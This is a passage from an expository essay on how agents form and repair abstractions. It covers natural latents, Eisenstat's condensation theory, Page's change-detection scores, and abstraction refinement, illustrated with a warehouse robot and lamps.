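Whether a natural latent exists depends on how the agents divide up their observations. Suppose a hidden switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each of the 20 warehouse lamps shows the switch's setting correctly 90 per cent of the time. Observing one lamp leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the switch, so the switch is not a natural latent over individual lamps. But if the agents divide the lamps into two groups of ten, the majority in either group shows the setting correctly more than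 99.8 per cent of the time, and the switch is very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on a division.

The main objection is that what makes a good summary depends on what it is for. If the lamps are random and independent, their only natural latent is a constant that carries no information. An agent that kept only natural latents would forget all the lamps, which is right for making deliveries but would leave it unable to report on the lamps. This doesn't refute the theorems, which are about which concepts agents can translate, not which ones they need. But it does mean that natural latents alone cannot resolve Konidaris's dilemma.

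### Organising information by the questions it answers

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* includes the agent's purposes from the start. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

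Suppose there are two questions. Their answers share 100 bits of information, and each also needs 20 bits of its own.

| Arrangement | Bits fetched for one question | Bits fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One compressed notebook | 140 | 140 |
| A separate notebook for each question | 120 | 240 |
| A shared notebook and two small ones | 120 | 140 |

The third arrangement is best in both cases. It fetches exactly as many bits as the answers contain, which makes it a *perfect condensation*. Eisenstat proved that if two systems of notebooks are nearly perfect for the same questions, their contents approximately correspond. Two agents that organise their information well for the same questions will therefore have similar concepts.

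Condensation would put the warehouse robot's position and battery level in notebooks for deliveries and each lamp in its own notebook. The robot would fetch only 9 bits to plan a delivery and 20 to report the lamps. The agent can answer typical questions from a small part of what it has stored, a property that *Condensation and relevance* (2026) calls *local relevance*.

Perfect condensation is sometimes impossible. One example is the door that opens only when exactly one of two random lamps is lit, with one question each about lamp A, lamp B and the door. Each answer is one bit, and any two answers together contain two bits, so no two share any information. In a perfect condensation, each question would therefore need its own one-bit notebook, for a total of three bits. But the three answers together contain only two bits, because any two determine the third.

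Demski suggests treating the given variables in condensation as questions we care about. This answers the objection about purposes by making the summary relative to a list of questions, but the list has to exist beforehand. If nobody expected a question about the lamps, the theory doesn't require a notebook about them. Condensation also doesn't account for the computation needed to get from the notebooks to an answer.

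*Research directions in condensation* (2026) gives an example of a nearly perfect condensation, in which the observations combine rolls of several biased dice, but calls for less artificial examples. Ordinary scenes are difficult because their details overlap in scale. The theorem works best when the agent can recover large features without the smaller ones, but an observer may need to see a branch to judge the shape of a tree. In a random walk, two good sets of summaries can divide the path at different points, so that one summary in the first set corresponds to several in the second.

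### Noticing that a description has failed

None of these methods can guarantee that the agent has kept the right details, particularly in a world so much larger than itself that it has to keep adapting. The agent therefore needs a way to discover its mistakes.

Some mistakes show up as failed predictions. Suppose a door has let the robot through 99 per cent of the time, and something may have reduced this to 50 per cent. A method that E. S. Page published in 1954 keeps a running score of the evidence for a change. The score starts at 1 and never falls below it. Each failure multiplies the score by 50 (0.5 divided by 0.01), and each success multiplies it by about 0.505. If a score of 1,000 triggers an alarm, the robot will notice a real change after four or five attempts on average, and false alarms will be about 5,000 attempts apart. Keeping the score takes almost no computation, but each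 alarm may start a search for what has changed that takes much more.

An alarm also doesn't show what is missing from the description. Anathema had no symbol for the bottle being in the cupboard and didn't need one, because a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor the gripper had to be in the cupboard. If someone had taken the bottle away, the robot's symbols would still have implied that it was in the cupboard, and planning with those symbols could not have corrected the mistake.

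Other failures don't cause an alarm. Suppose the warehouse robot finds its charger free on half of its visits, apparently at random. This could be truly random, or the charger could be free exactly when a certain lamp is lit, with the lamp equally likely to be lit or dark on each visit, regardless of its earlier state. The robot's record of positions, battery levels and rewards has the same probabilities in both cases, so no test of that record can distinguish them. But if the charger's availability does match the lamp, the robot could avoid every wasted trip by looking at the lamp.

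The robot can discover this only if it sometimes keeps the details it normally ignores. Suppose it records all 20 lamps whenever it reaches the charger. A lamp that has nothing to do with the charger has a chance of $2\cdot2^{-12}$ of matching the results perfectly over 12 visits, either always lit when the charger is free or always dark. With 20 lamps, the chance that any irrelevant one does so is at most

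$$20\cdot2\cdot2^{-12}\approx 0.01.$$

Twelve visits are therefore enough to identify the right lamp with reasonable confidence. If the robot also considers rules about whether exactly one of two lamps is lit, it has 190 pairs to test, but 16 visits are enough. The number of visits grows slowly because each visit eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules. Computation grows much faster. Identifying a lamp with only a small effect would still take hundreds of visits or more.

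### What it takes to repair one

Konidaris and colleagues used this kind of repair when they trained Anathema. The method first chose a few of the 30 variables for each skill. If the resulting rules were inaccurate, it tested the other variables one at a time and added back any that substantially improved the rules. Two rounds were enough. The method could add variables back because the recordings still contained all 30. But it could not restore information already lost in image compression, and a compression error had made it look as if driving to the cupboard could flip the light switch.

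An agent with a detailed model can also test its simple model before it acts. Edmund Clarke and colleagues developed one such method, called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, in 2000 to find errors in hardware and software. In planning, the agent finds a plan in the simple model and follows it step by step in the detailed one. If a step fails, the agent splits the abstract state where the two models disagree and plans again. In a deterministic world, checking a 50-step plan requires computing 50 detailed transitions instead of examining 419 million states. But the agent needs a correct detailed model, and it must plan again after each failed check.

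A robot can also plan at two levels. Konidaris and colleagues suggest combining approximate symbols with a low-level planner that can reject a high-level plan. The symbols might indicate that a bottle is within reach, while the low-level planner finds that a shelf blocks the arm. The high-level planner then looks for another plan. Konidaris and colleagues consider some compromise inevitable, because whether a grasp is possible can depend on the exact shape of everything nearby. The more accurate the symbols are, the less often the robot has to use the low-level planner, which is slower.

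Keeping raw records takes storage. The warehouse robot's full state is only 29 bits, so saving it every second takes about 310 kilobytes a day. Saving a one-megabyte camera image every second instead would take 86 gigabytes a day. Saving one image in 1,000, chosen at random, would reduce this to 86 megabytes. But if the robot visits the charger 20 times a day, it would then save an image of its arrival only about once every 50 days, and would need about 600 days to collect 12.

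The robot does much better if it saves an image at every arrival, which takes 20 megabytes a day and yields 12 images within the first day. It doesn't need to suspect that the lamp matters. It can already tell from its simple model that the charger is unpredictable and that a wasted trip takes, say, 10 minutes. Knowing in advance whether the charger was free could therefore save at most 5 minutes per visit on average, so no extra detail there could be worth more than that. For a door that opens 999 times in 1,000, with the same delay when it doesn't, the limit is 0.6 seconds. This method finds details that would improve predictions about actions the robot already takes, but it would miss a lamp that signals a shortcut the robot has never tried.
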